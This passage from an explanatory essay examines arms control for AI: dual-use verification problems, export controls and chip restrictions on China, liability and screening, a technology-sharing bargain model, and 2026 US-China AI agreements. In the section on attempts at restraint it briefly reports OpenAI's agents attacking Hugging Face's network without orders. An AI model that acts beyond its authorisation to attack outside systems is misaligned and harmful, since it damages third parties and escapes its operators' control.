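Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support the theory and that none contradicts it. They made these judgements themselves, so the total is less persuasive than the cases in which a technology changed category.

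Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. The Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

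Over the same period, it became harder to tell peaceful spacecraft from weapons. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while their talks on satellites were stuck, which is good evidence that the technology, and not only worsening relations, contributed to the failures.

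Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Yet under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's forces, because nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits apart from other industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal the secrets of their nuclear industry, but did not mention wider military risks.

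According to Vaynman and Volpe, drones moved into the worst category for arms control in about 2006, as commercial competition made small ones cheap and useful for many jobs. Civilian drones are so easy to convert into weapons that inspectors enforcing a ban would have to watch toy shops and home workshops as well as arms factories.

AI probably belongs in the same category. A model that repairs a bank's software may be able to break into another bank, and inspectors might have to look inside the system to learn how its owner uses it. Companies and armed forces would both object. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect treaties that limit military AI systems to fail. They suggest that governments limit what people do with AI instead of what AI they possess. A ban on attacking hospital networks, for instance, would not require inspecting models, but other countries could respond only after an attack.

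Their cases leave out components such as computer chips, and they think most of these would also be hard to control. The chips for the largest AI systems may be a partial exception, because few companies can make them and they fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Two governments could perhaps agree on how many chips each may run together without asking what every chip is for. Each would still have to let the other inspect some of its most valuable data centres.

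### Tools that act on commerce

A government can also regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. Export controls, for example, require a company to get a licence before selling certain goods to certain countries. They slow the spread of a technology but leave companies free to keep improving it at home. The controls fail when a buyer finds a reseller, turns to another country's suppliers or learns to make the product. They can also favour one side in a war, as Chinese controls on drone parts have done in Ukraine.

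Screening lets a company keep selling to almost everyone while it looks for the few dangerous customers. A DNA supplier can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Even if most suppliers screen their orders, an attacker may still find one that does not, split an order between several suppliers, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

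False alarms make screening expensive. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of them from a terrorist, and its software flags 99 per cent of dangerous orders and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The supplier will probably catch the terrorist, but its staff will also have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders. A supplier that skips these checks can charge less, so voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among companies in the same country, but not against competitors in countries without one.

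Liability suits unintended harm well, because a court can make a company pay for harm its products cause without proving that anyone meant to cause it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to care about only 1 per cent of the danger.

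Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. American nuclear power stations must buy insurance, and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the policy covers. However, insurers could not cover the deaths of a billion people either, and courts would be of little use afterwards. Liability is therefore better suited to harms such as hacked hospitals and faulty medical devices than to the worst catastrophes. It also has little effect on an army that deliberately uses a product to do harm.

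With staged access, a company gives a powerful product to a few trusted users before selling it widely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a head start, but a company can delay only its own product, so the head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Foreign governments may also worry when most of the trusted users are American companies, since anyone who receives a list of software flaws could exploit them as well as fix them.

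Governments and companies can also try to develop defensive technology first, an approach that Bostrom calls differential technological development. They might pay for vaccines, disease monitoring and software repairs before the dangers these protect against arrive. They can do this without an agreement with a rival, and nobody has to give up a useful product. The approach works less well when the defence protects a country's ability to attack. American missile defence, for example, probably encouraged Russia and China to build weapons that could get past it. A vaccine is usually less alarming, though a state that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against a rare disease might seem to be planning to spread the disease. Sharing the vaccine would remove most of that worry.

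### Do chip controls slow a race or sharpen it?

American controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the most important current attempt to restrain military AI through commerce. The most advanced chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, and only under licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A chip exporter now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in any of 21 other countries, more computing power than about 750 H200s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally need a licence too.

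Supporters of the controls argue that scarce chips leave China with less computing power for every purpose, including weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China's own chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The policy is partly supported by the contest model, in which both rivals spend less when one has a large lead. Chinese companies' efforts to rent chips abroad also suggest that the controls constrain them.

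Renting has been a large gap in the controls. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the new rule removed all of the 2026 share, China's remaining computing power would have to grow by a third to replace it. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to know how much it will remove.

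Smuggling may be another gap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on banned Nvidia chips. His claim, made in a social media post, needs independent confirmation.

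Critics' more basic objection is that the controls may increase the competition they are meant to slow. Because American officials cannot easily separate military from civilian computing, the rule on rented computing power applies to every company based in China and exempts only commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. A Chinese official may reasonably see this as an attempt to hold back the whole industry. Bessent strengthened that impression when he said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government in China's position would want its own chips even if it did not plan to attack anyone.

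China shows some sign of responding this way. Bessent said that it had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips. If it succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over Chinese computing. But the Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. It would probably have sought independence anyway, though the controls have given it a stronger reason to hurry.

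Both governments had military or national AI plans by 2017, so the controls did not start the AI competition. It is harder to tell whether they have intensified an arms race. A rise in China's military AI spending that its leaders justified by the controls would be good evidence, but much of that spending is secret. The publicly visible contest is mainly an industrial one over chips. The controls have not ended cooperation. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved.

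*Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a hostile rival is most dangerous when it is close behind. Strict controls that keep China far behind could therefore make an accident less likely, but leaky controls that keep it only slightly behind could make one more likely than having no controls at all. Nobody knows how close China would have to be for this danger to arise.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

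A leading state could instead offer technology to its rival. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up research that might lead to the most powerful technology.

Their model has two states that accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. A state reaches "transformative AI" when its knowledge hits some unknown level. The race then ends, and the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

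A discovery is worth more to a state whose rival doesn't have it. Each discovery produces a total benefit of α, and the states split this equally if both have the discovery, while the leader receives all of it if only the leader does. Suppose α is 2, the leader has made five discoveries, and the laggard has three of them. The leader receives (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 in each period, and the laggard receives 3. If the leader shares one more discovery, it receives 6 and the laggard receives 4.

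The leader may accept this loss because the bargain protects it from being overtaken and makes accidents less likely. If each state's research has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident in a period, the chance of at least one accident falls from 19 per cent when both do research to 10 per cent when only the leader does. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for the research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

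In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more, the leader is too confident to share. In the same example, making defeat less harmful prevents a bargain at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share its discoveries to avoid one. A bargain also becomes impossible if ordinary discoveries are too valuable, since the leader then loses too much by sharing them.

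If the leader paid the laggard in money instead of sharing technology, the leader would pull further ahead. Once the laggard had no hope of catching up, the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume the race before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier, and the agreement may collapse before it begins. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again. Money can still work in some conditions, for example when discoveries come slowly.

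Stafford and Trager also consider cheating. They find that a bargain can sometimes survive even if the laggard could do research in secret, because secret research costs money and might cause an accident that reveals it. A bargain can also sometimes survive if the leader can hide its discoveries, provided that the leader hands over something on a fixed schedule.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a real example of restraint. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return. The final treaty promised those countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty helps explain why only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to make nuclear weapons have them, but so do allies' promises of protection.

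*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* mentions critics of the bargain who think that sharing civilian nuclear technology may have done more harm than good. Some studies have found that countries which received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The danger would be greater with AI, because a country that helps a rival build better programming assistants may also be helping it to hack. An AI bargain would need something useful to share that does not bring the rival much closer to the dangerous technology. Tests for finding a model's faults and methods of preventing accidents might qualify.

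Commerce also makes a bargain between the leader and the laggard harder. The leader has little to offer if the laggard can download similar technology from a company or copy it from published research. The laggard's government would also have to stop its own companies from doing research that their customers want. Such a bargain is therefore easier to imagine for a few very large AI projects than for AI as a whole.

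### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground to its rivals. Coordinating the pace is harder, because each company would gain by continuing while the others slowed down, and competition law may restrict such agreements. By 1 December OpenAI had produced another powerful model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

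On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and not enforceable in court. Auditors may discover dangerous practices that a company would rather ignore, but the accord did not bind Chinese companies or set a common limit on the pace of development.

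The American and Chinese governments had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They disagreed on the name of the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

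An incident channel would be useful if an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The American government could tell China that it had not ordered the attack and explain how the company was stopping it. China might not believe this, since a government that had ordered an attack could say the same. Earlier exchanges about testing and smaller incidents could make the message more credible.

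According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement extends this to other military decisions.

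The agreement limits behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for AI, but this behaviour is hard to observe. An outsider who sees the damage from a drone strike often cannot tell whether a person approved the target. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour may also have little real control over them. The agreement would be more useful if the two governments defined a major action and agreed on what records to keep.

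None of these American-Chinese agreements limits how much computing power a country may use or how capable its models may become. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had called in July for more international cooperation and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military decisions. The agreements could make an accidental war less likely, but companies in both countries can keep improving the technology that worries the other side.
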